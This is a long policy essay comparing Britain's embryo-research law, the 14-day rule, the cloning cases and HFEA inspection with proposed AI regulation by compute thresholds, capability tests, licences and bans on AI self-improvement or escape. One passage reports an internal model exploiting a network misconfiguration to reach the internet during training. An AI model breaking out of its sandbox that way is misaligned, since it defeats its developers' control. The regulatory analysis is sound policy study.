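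That argument is also the best reason to doubt the 14-day rule as a precedent for AI. From 1990 to 2016 the rule barely restricted scientists, because a technical obstacle kept them from reaching the limit, so their compliance in those years proves little. The decade since then is better evidence. Researchers have been destroying embryos at day 14 because the law requires it, as the Nuffield Council on Bioethics pointed out in June 2026, and the limit has not moved. An official Dutch advisory body recommended a 28-day limit in 2023. Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026) reports that the Dutch Senate voted by 38 to 35 in November 2026 to let scientists create embryos for research, under a law that still requires them to stop at 14 days.

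### Counting training operations

Training compute is the obvious AI counterpart to days. Developers know the figure in advance, and a large run leaves evidence in chip orders, electricity bills and computer logs. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's law on frontier AI starts at 10²⁶, as does the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that would create federal oversight. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* sets the threshold for a training licence at 10²⁵. In all four cases, crossing the threshold brings duties or a licence requirement, but none of them makes crossing it a crime.

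A compute limit weakens over time because researchers keep finding better training methods, cleaner data and more efficient model designs, so developers need fewer operations each year to reach a given level of ability. Suppose a model with some worrying ability takes 10²⁶ operations to train today. The table shows how many operations the same ability would take in later years if efficiency improved threefold or sixfold a year.

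| Years from now | Threefold improvement a year | Sixfold improvement a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

After three years, the developer needs 1/27 of the original compute at the slower rate (3 × 3 × 3 = 27) and 1/216 at the faster one. A law with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would stop covering new models with that ability almost at once. A threshold of 10²⁵ would last about 25 months at the slower rate and 15 months at the faster one. Under ControlAI's threshold, a run of 6 × 10²⁴ operations needs no licence, and it would still need none after three years of threefold annual improvement, when a run of that size would produce the ability that takes 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations today.

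A compute limit gets looser every year if Parliament leaves it unchanged, whereas the 14-day limit on embryo research does not. Better culture methods made it possible to grow embryos to day 14, but they did not make the primitive streak appear earlier.

Setting the number very high at the outset, as Warnock's committee in effect did, would not solve the problem. If the ban were set at 10²⁹ operations, a thousand times the higher of the two current figures, developers could get the forbidden level of ability from a run of 10²⁶ after a little over six years of threefold annual improvement. At sixfold, it would take them less than four years, whereas laboratories took 26 years to come close to the 14-day limit.

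Training compute also leaves out the work a model does after training. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and it usually does better on hard problems when allowed more of them. The same model, with no extra training, can be much more capable when its owner uses more computing to run it. The FRONTIER Act counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training in which the model gets a reward for good results) towards the 10²⁶ threshold, but not the computing a model uses to produce its answers.

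A larger training run does not always produce a better model. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier, even though GPT-5 was more capable. Epoch did not expect this to become the norm, and across many models more compute still tends to bring more ability. That correlation is enough to help a regulator decide which models to examine first, but a criminal court would need a much closer connection between training compute and harm.

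Another problem with the FRONTIER Act is that an official in the Commerce Department could raise the 10²⁶ figure by regulation but not lower it. The official would have to consider at least every two years whether an increase was warranted. One reason to allow increases is that runs of 10²⁶ may become routine and prove harmless. But the bill also requires the official to set the figure so that it covers the models that present catastrophic risk, taking gains in efficiency into account. If those gains made smaller runs dangerous, the figure would be too high, and the official would have to wait for Congress to lower it.

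ControlAI would also require a licence for any data centre or cloud provider operating above 10¹⁷ operations a second. This threshold measures hardware, which an inspector can count. A centre at exactly that speed would have to run continuously for about three years to complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations, so the rule would cover facilities much smaller than frontier training requires. That would leave a margin for gains in efficiency, but it would also give the regulator many more licence holders to supervise.

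### Testing what a model can do

A limit on ability would directly address what people fear. Parliament might forbid anyone to build a model that can plan a biological attack or break into a bank without help, however many operations its training took. More efficient training would therefore not weaken the limit. But an inspector would need a way to test for these abilities, and the results of current tests depend heavily on how the tester runs them.

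METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon". This is the length of task, judged by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave readings of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours, depending on its method. If the law banned any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, about a working week, OpenAI would have committed an offence according to the two higher readings but not the lowest.

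METR does not present these figures as precise, and it regards readings above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. Longer tasks might narrow the range, but testers would have to keep writing longer ones as fast as models learned to complete them, and a task that takes a skilled person several weeks is expensive to write and check.

On one day in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation obtained two very different scores for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. The foundation's ARC-AGI-3 test puts a model in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes information to the model and carries out its actions. It scored 99.9 per cent with another harness, which used features OpenAI had designed for managing what the model keeps in view. Both scores are valid for different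 purposes. The foundation uses the standard harness to compare models fairly, while a regulator worried about misuse would want the higher score, because a criminal would use the best software available. Even the highest score so far is not an upper limit, since somebody may write a better harness next month.

Warnock wanted to keep this kind of dispute out of court. A developer charged with exceeding the limit could argue that the prosecution's test harness was unrealistic, or that its analysts had scored the attempts wrongly, and both sides would call experts. A ban tied to a score would also give developers a reason to test their own models badly. The regulator could run the tests itself, but it would need full access to the model and staff as skilled as the developer's.

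Timing is also a problem. An embryologist knows on day one when the experiment has to end, but a developer learns what a model can do only by training and then testing it, by which time the offence may already have happened. Testing at intervals during training would help, unless the relevant ability depended on a harness that nobody had tried yet.

Embryologists face a similar problem with embryo models, which are stem-cell structures that imitate an early embryo. Chan points out that these structures don't begin with fertilisation, so they have no "day zero" to count from. Some guidelines would apply the limit to structures with the potential to develop into a human organism, but nobody can confirm that potential without letting a structure grow past the point where it would matter. *A two-tier framework for responsible research on human embryo models* proposes using visible features. Most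 research would stop when the neural tube closes, or when limb buds and a set number of somites (the blocks of tissue that later form the spine and muscles) have appeared. This corresponds to about day 28 of normal development, and work up to the equivalent of day 56 would need closer oversight. A trained observer can find a limb bud under a microscope, but AI researchers have no comparable way to tell from a model's weights that it is a fixed distance from a dangerous ability.

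### Banning an activity

A statute could instead prohibit certain AI activities, whatever the model's size or score. The leading candidate is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems, which then make further improvements, perhaps faster than people can check them. ControlAI proposes a prohibition under the heading "No AIs Improving AIs", and another on systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks. Both would apply even to models below the compute thresholds.

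The self-improvement ban is difficult to draft. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) distinguishes a single, bounded improvement from one that improves the process for making further improvements. He asks whether it would count as self-improvement if engineers used a coding agent (a model that writes and runs software) to improve their model-training system, or if the agent ran the experiments and picked the best results. Without a clear definition, he is not sure what a ban would prohibit. Lorica is wary of new regulation, but supporters of the ban would have to answer the same questions before a prosecutor could use it.

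Taken literally, a ban on AI improving AI would cover a programmer who accepts a model's correction to one line of training code. It would also cover a company that uses an old model to remove spam from the training data for a new one. Few people want prison sentences for either. A narrower ban might apply only when no human approves the changes, but a company could then have one engineer approve several hundred changes in an afternoon. The law could instead allow AI to do up to half of the research, but someone would have to decide how to measure half. If an engineer spends an hour choosing an experiment and an agent spends a night running it, the agent has done most of the work by time but perhaps less than half by importance.

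Banning superintelligence has both the same problem and the timing problem. Models already outperform most people at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy, so the law would need a list of "general tasks" and tests for them. ControlAI's ban on escape from a designated environment starts with a clear event, but it also covers authorised access to outside systems if the regulator considers the extent of the access unsafe, which is a matter of judgment.

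The 1990 Act offers an example of a workable ban on an activity. It forbids anyone to place a human embryo in an animal, a single physical act with a clear before and after. Some AI rules could take the same form. A law could prohibit connecting a model to the open internet while it is in training, or letting an untested internal model change the system that trains its successor. An inspector could check access records for both. Lorica reports that OpenAI has cut off live internet access in its training environment, and that in September 2026 one of its internal models had exploited a network misconfiguration to gain limited access. A ban on deliberately connecting a model would not have covered that incident, so the law would also need a duty to keep the model isolated, with a defence for companies that had taken all reasonable steps.

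Another proposal, which Lorica finds more practical in principle, would require laboratories to evaluate an internal model before using it to develop the next one. An inspector could easily check that an evaluation took place. Lorica worries about who would set the criteria and decide whether a model had passed, and he doubts that a laboratory's own assessment would be enough. Those are questions for a licensing body, so this rule would work better as a condition of a licence than as an absolute ban.

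### The case for a fixed limit and for judgment

Supporters of a fixed limit argue first that it gives researchers certainty. A scientist who stops at day 13 is safe from prosecution and does not need a lawyer to confirm it. When the HFEA's members discussed extending the period, they still wanted a defined upper limit, for public confidence and clarity among researchers.

The 14-day rule is also easier to enforce, because the prosecutor only has to prove how long the scientist kept the embryo. A regulator with a few inspectors can enforce it against a famous professor, who might well win an argument about scientific merit.

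Warnock relied most on a third argument, about gradual erosion. She wrote that only "a fixed and invariable obstacle" can block a slippery slope. This may be the best argument for a fixed limit on AI, because a body that judges each case tends to compare it with the last one. Suppose a regulator licenses a model, and the next application is for one that is 10 per cent more capable by some agreed measure. The regulator would find it hard to refuse a model so close to one it has already allowed. After 24 such decisions, each of them reasonable, it would have licensed a model about ten times as capable as the first without ever deciding that an increase of that size was acceptable.

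Chan answers the general form of this argument by saying that a limit can be moved without starting a slide. She compares the limit to a fence, from behind which people can study the ground ahead before deciding whether to move it. She adds that policies in controversial areas should be open to change, and gives the example of votes for women, which opponents might have called a slippery slope and most people now call progress. Her reply works well for embryos, because researchers can study monkeys and embryo models before anyone votes on extending the limit to day 28. It is less reassuring for AI, because researchers can learn a good deal from smaller models but cannot be sure that a larger one won't have abilities the smaller ones did not show.

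Judgment can match the risk of a training run more closely than a fixed compute limit can. Two runs of 2 × 10²⁶ operations can differ enormously in risk if one produces a model that forecasts the weather and the other an agent that writes software and can use the internet, yet a fixed limit would apply equally to both. It would also apply regardless of precautions, so a company that kept its model isolated and constantly monitored would face the same limit as one that did not. This is less of a problem for the 14-day rule because 15-day embryos differ little from one another.

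Judgment also lets the regulator learn from experience. The HFEA can attach a new condition to the next licence if the last project went badly, whereas extending the 14-day limit needs an Act of Parliament. Warnock feared such a change might need another inquiry as elaborate as her own. If lawmakers set an AI limit at a number that blocked useful medical research or allowed something dangerous, correcting it could take years, while the technology changed several times.

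Officials cannot yet be sure of recognising a dangerous application, and legislators cannot be sure where to set a fixed limit. But officials can revise their judgements as the tests improve.

### A threshold that triggers a licence

The 1990 Act sets a fixed limit and has the HFEA judge each project within it. The HFEA's proposal for a 28-day limit keeps this structure and adds a step. The usual tests would apply up to day 14, the applicant would have to justify each extra day from day 14 to day 28, and no justification would be accepted after day 28.

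For AI, compute works much better as the trigger for requiring a licence than as the final limit, because mistakes do less harm there. If a company plans a harmless run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations and the law requires a licence above 10²⁶, the company loses some time and money applying for one. If the law bans runs of that size, the company can't build the model and nobody benefits from it. When deciding on a licence, the regulator can also consider what the compute figure leaves out, such as how long the model will reason before it answers, what tools it will have and how the company will guard the weights.

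The trigger does not catch a dangerous model that falls below it, and gains in efficiency will make such models more common. If efficiency improved threefold a year, a minister would have to lower a threshold of 10²⁶ to below 10²³ within about six and a half years to keep covering the same level of ability, and by then a great many ordinary companies and universities would need licences. A body that handles a few dozen projects, like the HFEA's research side, could not process that many applications. It would be better to let the regulator call in a particular model below the threshold when tests or incidents give it reason to, and to accept that it will miss some.

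The regulator must also be free to refuse an application, or the threshold is only a reporting requirement.

No quantity measured so far could do for AI everything the 14-day limit does for embryos. A compute ceiling is easy to enforce, but it would need regular tightening to keep restricting the same capabilities. Parliament could give it an expiry date, perhaps two years ahead, so that ministers had to present new evidence and a new figure. This would be a stopgap, though the figure would be as clear as a number of days while it lasted. But it would not give the public the assurance Warnock wanted from a fixed limit, and companies would lobby over every renewal.

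The absolute prohibitions would then have to cover acts that an inspector can find in a record, such as giving an untested model control over the training of its successor. Such prohibitions would not weaken as training became more efficient, but they would leave the main question, how capable a model anyone may build, to the licensing body.

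## How courts and Parliament dealt with science the Act had not foreseen

A licensing body can judge only what its statute covers, and the drafters of an AI statute would have to describe a technology that is still changing. The drafters of the 1990 Act had the same difficulty. They defined an embryo as a live human embryo "where fertilisation is complete". Seven years later the Roslin Institute announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned without fertilisation.

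### Cloned embryos and the word "fertilisation"

The scientists who made Dolly replaced the nucleus of a sheep's egg with the nucleus of a cell from an adult sheep, a technique called cell nuclear replacement. A human embryo made this way might supply stem cells to treat a patient or, if placed in a womb, might grow into a cloned child. British ministers wanted to allow the research but prevent reproductive cloning. In 1997 their lawyers advised that the 1990 Act already covered such embryos, so the HFEA could license research on them and refuse to license their use for reproduction.

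Bruno Quintavalle, a campaigner for the Pro-Life Alliance, argued in court that the Act did not cover embryos made by cell nuclear replacement. On 15 November 2001 the High Court agreed. Mr Justice Crane accepted that the product was naturally described as an embryo, at least once it had two cells, but held that it fell outside the Act because it was not made by fertilisation. In UK Parliament's *HL Deb 26 November 2001 vol 629 cc10-60* (2001), the record of a debate 11 days later, the health minister Lord Hunt explained that anyone in Britain could now create a cloned embryo, for research or to produce a baby, without a licence. The HFEA had said it would not license reproductive cloning, but that policy could no longer prevent it.

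The government appealed and meanwhile introduced an emergency bill, which became the Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001. The bill completed its passage on 29 November, two weeks after the judgment (UK Parliament, *HL Deb 05 December 2001 vol 629 c145WA*, 2001). The 2001 Act made it an offence, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman a human embryo created other than by fertilisation. The drafters avoided the word "cloning" because people used it to mean different things and the science was developing quickly. An inspector or prosecutor only had to ask how the embryo was created. The 1990 Act applied to embryos created by fertilisation, and the HFEA could license their use, but nobody could place an embryo created by any other means in a woman.

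Parliament was able to act this quickly because the bill left out most of the subject. Baroness Knight of Collingtree complained that it did not define an embryo or stop anyone making cloned embryos or putting them into animals or artificial wombs. She also said that a former Attorney-General and other lawyers had warned ministers about the gap before the debate that January. Baroness Walmsley, who supported the research, had wanted a ban on reproductive cloning since January, but thought taking a bill through all its stages in the Lords in a day treated Parliament with contempt. Lord Hunt did not claim the bill was comprehensive. The government would wait for the courts before deciding what to do about research on cloned embryos, and that research remained unregulated for another two months.

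The Court of Appeal reversed the High Court's decision on 18 January 2002, and the House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld the reversal in March 2003. In *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle*, Lord Bingham reasoned that a court should read a disputed provision in the context of the whole statute and the problem that led Parliament to pass it. Parliament had wanted to protect live human embryos outside the body. The words "where fertilisation is complete" set the point at which protection began, and Parliament had not meant them to exclude embryos made in other ways. The HFEA could therefore license cell nuclear replacement.

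Quintavalle also relied on section 3 of the Act, which prohibited replacing the nucleus of a cell of an embryo and so appeared to ban the technique even if the Act covered it. Lord Bingham answered that the technique replaces the nucleus of an egg, which is not an embryo until the new nucleus is in place. *Using a moot to develop students’ understanding of human cloning* suggests that the same result could be reached on the ground that replacing the nucleus of an existing embryo destroys it, while the Dolly technique destroys no embryo. By reading the definition broadly and the ban literally, the judges produced the policy that ministers had wanted since 1997.

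*Shoddy judgement from law lords*, published by the Progress Educational Trust, disputes Lord Bingham's premise that Parliament in 1990 did not know an embryo could be created without fertilisation. The Warnock Report had discussed cell nuclear replacement in 1984. If Parliament knew of the possibility, it may have chosen the word "fertilisation" deliberately. Section 3 gives this argument some support, since Parliament could hardly have banned one kind of nuclear replacement without having thought about the subject. Even so, it is hard to believe that a Parliament so concerned about embryos meant to leave some of them unregulated.

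An AI authority could not count on judges to rescue its statute in the same way. Kelly (2024), in *Applying Laws Across Time*, distinguishes working out what a statute means from "recasting" it, which is treating it as if Parliament had used different words. In 1981, a bare majority of the Lords allowed nurses to carry out a new kind of drug-induced abortion, although the statute required a doctor to terminate the pregnancy. One dissenting judge called the result rewriting. More recently, the Supreme Court refused to treat digital editions as "newspapers" for a tax exemption written in 1972. Kelly objects that recasting gives judges some of the legislature's power, and that people cannot predict when a court will do it. A judgment also normally applies to what people have already done, whereas Parliament can choose to change the law only for the future.

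Suppose an AI statute requires a licence to "train" a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a company links several smaller models into a system as capable as a model above that threshold. A judge who followed Lord Bingham might decide that Parliament had meant to cover such systems. The company's directors would then learn from the judgment that they had been committing an offence. A judge who kept to the literal wording of the statute would acquit them, and every other company could copy the design. In the cloning case, the final ruling came 16 months after the High Court's.

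### Tissue typing and the word "suitable"

Zain Hashmi had beta thalassaemia, a blood disorder that required regular transfusions. *What the House of Lords Hashmi ruling really means*, from the Progress Educational Trust, recounts that he might die without a compatible tissue donor, and that a sibling was the most likely match. His mother had conceived naturally in the hope of having a matching donor, but the baby was healthy and did not match. The parents then turned to IVF. Doctors would take a cell from each embryo and test it for the disease and for Zain's tissue type. They could treat Zain with stem cells from the resulting child's umbilical cord.

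In 2002 the HFEA agreed to license treatment that involved choosing an embryo to help an existing child. Josephine Quintavalle, for the campaign group Comment on Reproductive Ethics, argued that the HFEA had no power to do so because choosing an embryo for this purpose was not treatment of the mother. She won in the High Court that December but lost in the Court of Appeal the following May.

In *Quintavalle v Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority*, decided in April 2005, the Lords also ruled against her. They reasoned that a course of treatment can include procedures that do not directly affect the woman, and that the Act let the HFEA license tests of whether an embryo was "suitable" to place in her. They held that the word "suitable" "leaves its content to be determined entirely by context". They also relied on the Warnock Report, which had expected techniques to develop and wanted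 an authority to deal with those that raised fundamental ethical questions.

In 2003 the judges had to work around a definition, but in 2005 they only had to apply a loose word that Parliament had chosen. Loose wording is a safer way for a statute to accommodate new techniques, but it also gave the HFEA a great deal of power. According to BMJ's *Law lords give the go ahead for creation of "saviour siblings"*, the judges thought the HFEA could let parents select embryos on social grounds, although they considered such a licence unlikely. The loose wording also did not prevent a long dispute. Laura Riley, the director of the Progress Educational Trust, a charity that supports such treatment, says in the trust's *Law lords back saviour siblings* that the litigation had severely hampered the Hashmis' attempts to have a child who could help Zain.

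In 2008 Parliament listed the purposes for which clinics may test embryos, including tissue typing to help a sibling with a serious medical condition, and prohibited sex selection for non-medical reasons. The HFEA had made the first decision on a new technique, the courts had confirmed its power to do so, and Parliament then approved the practice and narrowed the HFEA's discretion. An AI statute could plan for this sequence, for example by requiring Parliament to review the regulator's most important decisions every few years.

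### Embryo models

Parliament dealt with cloning in the same reform. As *Germline Genetic Modification and Identity* explains, the 2008 amendments made explicit that the Act covers all human embryos, however they are created, and incorporated the 2001 Act's ban on using cloned embryos for reproduction. Section 1 now defines an embryo as "a live human embryo". Jackson (2024), in *Regulating embryo models in the UK*, calls this an unusual definition because it contains the word it defines. It does not help a laboratory decide whether the Act covers an embryo model grown from stem cells.

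The HFEA works on the assumption that embryo models are not embryos. Scientists therefore need no licence to make them, can grow them for as long as they like and can use them for any purpose. Jackson writes that placing one in a woman would be wholly unethical but not illegal. Researchers also find the models attractive because a laboratory could make hundreds of thousands of them and standardise them by gene editing, whereas donated embryos are scarce.

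Jackson doubts that a court would extend the Act to embryo models as it did to cloned embryos. In 2003 everyone accepted that a cloned embryo was an embryo, and the dispute was over whether the Act covered that kind. Most scientists do not regard the models as embryos. That could change if the models improve so much that an examiner could tell them from embryos only by knowing their origin.

Ministers have the power to widen the definition of an embryo by regulation, which could close the gap quickly, but they have never used it. Using it for embryo models would bring in the full licensing regime. Every researcher in the field would need a licence before continuing work, and the HFEA could not offer lighter rules.

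Australia's experience shows a risk of applying the full regime to embryo models. Its legislation defines a human embryo partly by what an entity could become, so it can cover structures that began as stem cells. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics reports that a legal interpretation treating the models as embryos has effectively halted research on them there.

In 2024, the Progress Educational Trust and Cambridge Reproduction, a university research network, published a voluntary code of practice for research on embryo models in Britain. Scientists took a similar step in the 1980s, when a voluntary licensing authority oversaw embryo research before the HFEA existed. The Nuffield Council supports the code but doubts it will be enough in the long run. If researchers made a model that could feel pain, for example, public anger might push ministers or judges into a hasty decision. The Council wants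 Parliament to amend the Act to distinguish embryo models from embryos, ban implanting the models in people or animals for reproduction, and set up a "sandbox", a supervised trial in which a regulator can test lighter rules.

An AI statute would need a similar choice of regimes. Suppose a small model, far below the compute threshold, turned out to be good at designing computer viruses. A minister whose only option was full licensing of every model that size would probably hesitate, because thousands of harmless models would need licences too. A power to require one safety test, or secure storage of the weights, would be easier to use in time.

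### How long each change took

The table measures the time from a scientific result to a change in British law.

| Scientific result | Legal change | Lag | Legal position during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning: Roslin announces Dolly, 1997 | Emergency Act bans placing cloned embryos in women, 2001 | 4 years | Ministers believed the HFEA controlled it, until the High Court disagreed |
| Cloning: the same result | House of Lords confirms that the 1990 Act covers cloned embryos, 2003 | 6 years | Research unregulated from November 2001 to January 2002 |
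| Cloning: the same result | Parliament amends the definition of an embryo, 2008 | 11 years | The courts' reading applied |
| Mitochondrial donation: Newcastle University reports transfers between fertilised human eggs, 2010 | Regulations permit treatment, 2015 | 5 years | Treatment prohibited |
| Embryo culture beyond 12 days: two teams report it, 2016 | None by late 2026 | 10 years so far | Research prohibited after 14 days |

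The harm a delay causes depends on how Parliament drafted the original ban. Researchers who want to study a 20-day embryo have had to wait ten years, which has also delayed whatever they might have learned about miscarriage. The ban does not cover embryo models, so the delay has left them without legal limits. If Parliament has no AI licensing statute, any delay leaves developers free to continue. Under a broad ban on unlicensed frontier training, a developer with a new technique would instead have to wait for permission.

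Mitochondrial donation took five years to permit after the Newcastle result, even though Parliament had created the power to permit it two years before that result. Ministers needed that time to gather safety evidence and consult the public. A regulator with full authority to approve the treatment would have needed much of the same evidence, so delegating that authority would probably have saved months rather than years.

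### The HFEA's request for more room

The HFEA's *Modernising fertility law* (2023) contains 15 proposals for changing the 1990 Act, two of which concern new science. The HFEA wants explicit discretion to support innovation and wants Parliament to "future-proof" the Act. It complains that some developments now require the government to reopen the whole Act, which rarely happens because of competition for parliamentary time.

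Before authorising a new clinical process, the HFEA currently considers whether the process would make tissues or cells ineffective or harm the recipient. This test came from an EU directive on the safe movement of tissues and cells between member states, and it is unclear how it applies to a process that may affect the patient but not the cells. The HFEA would prefer to approve unproven techniques provisionally. It could restrict a technique to named clinics for a fixed period, require them to report results, and then extend, widen or revoke the approval.

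For the 14-day rule, the HFEA suggests a power like the one Parliament created for mitochondrial donation, which would let the government change the limit with the approval of both Houses but without a new Act. It also proposes regular reports to a parliamentary committee, so that nobody sees it as "writing its own rules". It asks for no change on heritable genome editing for now, because the technique is not yet safe or effective enough.

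The government has acknowledged in general terms that the law needs updating, but has shown little sign of acting. Danielle Hamm, the director of the Nuffield Council, wrote in PoliticsHome's *We're reviewing the 14-day limit on human embryo research* that the government had not formally responded to the 2023 recommendations. The Council was still urging ministers to act in June 2026, and its own report on the 14-day rule was due that autumn. The HFEA has been asking publicly for concrete reforms since 2020.

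### The pace of AI

OpenAI rates its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks on its own scale, where "Critical" is the level above "High". It first treated a model as High, as a precaution, in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published in February. In September it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The two events were about seven months apart, while Parliament's delay over cloning lasted four years. The comparison is limited because these ratings are a company's judgments of its own products, and moving up a level is not the same kind of event as cloning a sheep.

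The HFEA's ordinary procedures would also struggle at this pace. A regulator that took four months to decide on a High model, the HFEA's target for most research projects, could have only three months left before a Critical one appeared. Between 2009 and July 2016 the HFEA revised its code of practice about once every nine or ten months. That is frequent for a regulator, but OpenAI took less time than that to move up a level.

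Delegation could remove several of these delays. Without a vote in Parliament, a regulator can change the tests that a developer must run, restrict a model to named users or demand better protection for its weights. Ministers can move a compute threshold or widen a definition by regulation, if the statute allows it. This is faster than passing a new Act but can still be slow. Ministers set up an expert group on stem cell research in June 1999, and Parliament approved the resulting research purposes 19 months later, in January 2001.

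Other delays end only when Parliament acts. The HFEA cannot give itself the power to fine a clinic, and no regulator can lift a ban that the statute makes absolute. Parliament must also decide whether to regulate something entirely new, unless it has already given ministers the power to do so. Parliament could shorten later delays by creating such powers in advance, as it did for mitochondrial disease, but only for developments somebody had thought of. OpenAI defined its Critical level before any of its models reached it, so a statute could have attached duties to that level in advance. Covering a danger no one has listed would still require a more general power.

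There is good evidence that a slow statute like the 1990 Act does little harm if the activity already needs a licence and the regulator can change licence conditions quickly. The HFEA needed no change in the law to license the Francis Crick Institute in London to edit the genes of human embryos for research, using a technique that did not exist in 1990. It had also approved tissue typing years before Parliament mentioned it in the Act. If a licensed AI model proved unexpectedly good at hacking, a regulator could likewise require the developer to withdraw it from most users while testers examined it.

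Licence conditions cannot control a new activity that needs no licence. The HFEA had a firm policy against reproductive cloning, but it became useless within a day in November 2001, when the High Court ruled that the Act did not apply. Today the HFEA cannot impose conditions on a laboratory that works only with embryo models. Conditions also cannot permit work that the Act prohibits, and the HFEA concedes that trials and regulatory sandboxes could not extend what the Act allows unless Parliament said so.

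For AI, licence conditions that can be set quickly only help with systems that the statute defines as needing a licence. That definition should be broad enough to include systems assembled from smaller models and models whose abilities come mostly from computing used after training. For systems the definition still missed, the statute could let ministers impose control at once, by an order that lapsed unless both Houses approved it within, say, 28 days. In 2001 Parliament passed the cloning bill within 14 days of the judgment that prompted it, and spent only the last few of those days on it. Both Houses could therefore vote on such an order in time, and members would have longer to read it than they had to read the bill.

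## What the HFEA's records show about inspection, staff and money

A licence condition works only if somebody checks that the licence holder is keeping it. The HFEA does this with fewer than 90 staff, and it publishes enough about their visits and costs for a reader to judge whether the same methods would work on an AI company.

### Licences, visits and incidents

The figures in the table come from the HFEA's *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026), which covers the year to the end of March 2026.

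| | 2024-25 | 2025-26 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinics and research establishments | 139 | 136 |
| Inspections | 88 | 92 |
| New licence applications | 3 | 3 |
| Licence renewals | 24 | 50 |
| Applications to test embryos for a new genetic condition | 45 | 84 |
| Staff (full-time equivalent) | 82 | 85 |
| Fee income | £7.0m | £6.8m |
| Government grant | £0.4m | £1.1m |
| Operating expenditure | £7.3m | £8.8m |

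The annual report counts clinics and research establishments together, but the HFEA's *The fertility sector 2024/25* (2025) counts them separately. It lists 107 establishments licensed to treat patients, 19 to do research and 15 only to store eggs, sperm and embryos. The total of 141 is two more than the annual report gives for the same year. Research is the closer parallel to training a frontier model, and about one in seven of the licensed establishments is licensed for it.

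The HFEA's compliance figures exclude establishments that only do research, so they are evidence about fertility clinics and don't show that licensing research works. Inspectors recorded 131 breaches in 2024/25, six critical and 63 major. Unsuitable staffing levels for the licensed work can be a critical breach, and keeping embryos after the patients' consent to storage has expired can be a major one. The HFEA (2026) also heard at its March board meeting that compliance was high, but that remark was about the sector as a whole.

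Clinics report their own incidents, and in 2025-26 they sent in 1,064 reports, including near misses, up from 929 the year before. The annual report also gives a total of 961 incidents, presumably without the near misses. More than 99 per cent of treatment cycles in 2024/25 passed without an incident, and no incident that year fell into the most serious grade. When reports rose in 2024/25, the HFEA welcomed the increase because it thought clinics might have become more diligent after two high-profile incidents. Forty-two clinics reported nothing, and the HFEA cautions that this does not necessarily make them safer. An AI authority would have the same trouble interpreting its figures, since a developer that reports no incidents may not have noticed them.

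The HFEA's only sanctions are to refuse, suspend or revoke a licence, or to add conditions to it. Adding conditions is therefore its only option between asking a clinic to improve and stopping its work. BioNews' *UK fertility clinics safety improves despite major incident* describes one of the rare suspensions. In March 2024 the HFEA suspended the licence of the Homerton clinic in London after one incident of the most serious grade and two of the next grade down. It lifted the suspension that August, once the clinic had taken corrective action.

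### What the 2023 review found wanting

The Department of Health and Social Care's *Independent review of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA)* (2023), led by Roland Green, found the HFEA capable. It advised against merging it with the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health and social care in England and has over 3,000 employees. Green thought a merger would put at risk the special knowledge needed to inspect embryo laboratories. The same reasoning favours a separate AI authority over an extra team inside a general regulator.

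Green supported giving the HFEA a power to impose fines, particularly for one-off breaches. Inspectors try to work with a clinic until it has corrected its failings, which can be slow and takes up a lot of their time. Green also supported ending the rule that an inspector must visit every clinic in person at least once every two years, so that the HFEA could decide how often to go. Neither change has happened.

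He wanted to keep the post of "person responsible" but let its holder delegate more. Some people hold the post at several clinics at once, although the job requires them to be there in person, and they could be overstretched, according to the review. The HFEA has asked for a power to recognise deputies.

The review also described the difficulties of running a very small regulator. The HFEA was losing between 5 and 10 per cent of its inspectors each year and about a fifth of its IT staff. Many of those who left said they liked the organisation but could earn more in the private sector and saw little chance of promotion. The HFEA had no permanent lawyer, and borrowing lawyers from a law firm cost about £50,000 a year more than employing one. The IT programme that included its new system for collecting data from clinics ran about £2 million over budget and three years late. For comparison, the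 HFEA spent £7.2 million in total in 2022-23.

A body of this size still has little spare capacity. Applications to test embryos for a new genetic condition nearly doubled in 2025-26, and the HFEA completed only 34 per cent of them within its target of 60 working days. An AI authority could expect surges in applications too, because rival developers tend to release models within weeks of one another.

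The HFEA's best safety result, a fall in multiple births from IVF, owes little to sanctions. Transferring two or more embryos at once raises the risk of twins or triplets, whose births are more dangerous for mother and children. In 2007 the HFEA began a campaign to cut multiple births to 10 per cent of IVF births. It revised its code of practice and worked with the medical profession, but never made single-embryo transfers compulsory. The rate fell from 23 per cent in 2007 to 5 per cent in 2021. The HFEA could track the decline because clinics must report every treatment to its register.

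Persuasion has worked less well with "add-ons", the extra treatments that clinics offer alongside IVF. The HFEA gave some of them a red rating because no good trial had shown that they work, and the review found that some clinics still offered them routinely. Doctors could count twins and agreed that they were a risk, but opinion on add-ons is divided. Developers disagree about most AI risks too, so an AI authority should not rely on persuasion alone.

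### What an inspector relies on

An HFEA inspector studies a clinic's data and its patients' comments before visiting. Each inspector looks after the same group of clinics and gets to know them. The HFEA lists only five of its 88 inspections in 2024/25 as unannounced.

If 15 companies needed a licence to train frontier models, an authority that made 92 inspections a year could visit each of them six times a year, so the number of licence holders would not prevent the method from working for AI. But the HFEA's inspectors depend on several features of an embryo laboratory that an AI company may not share.

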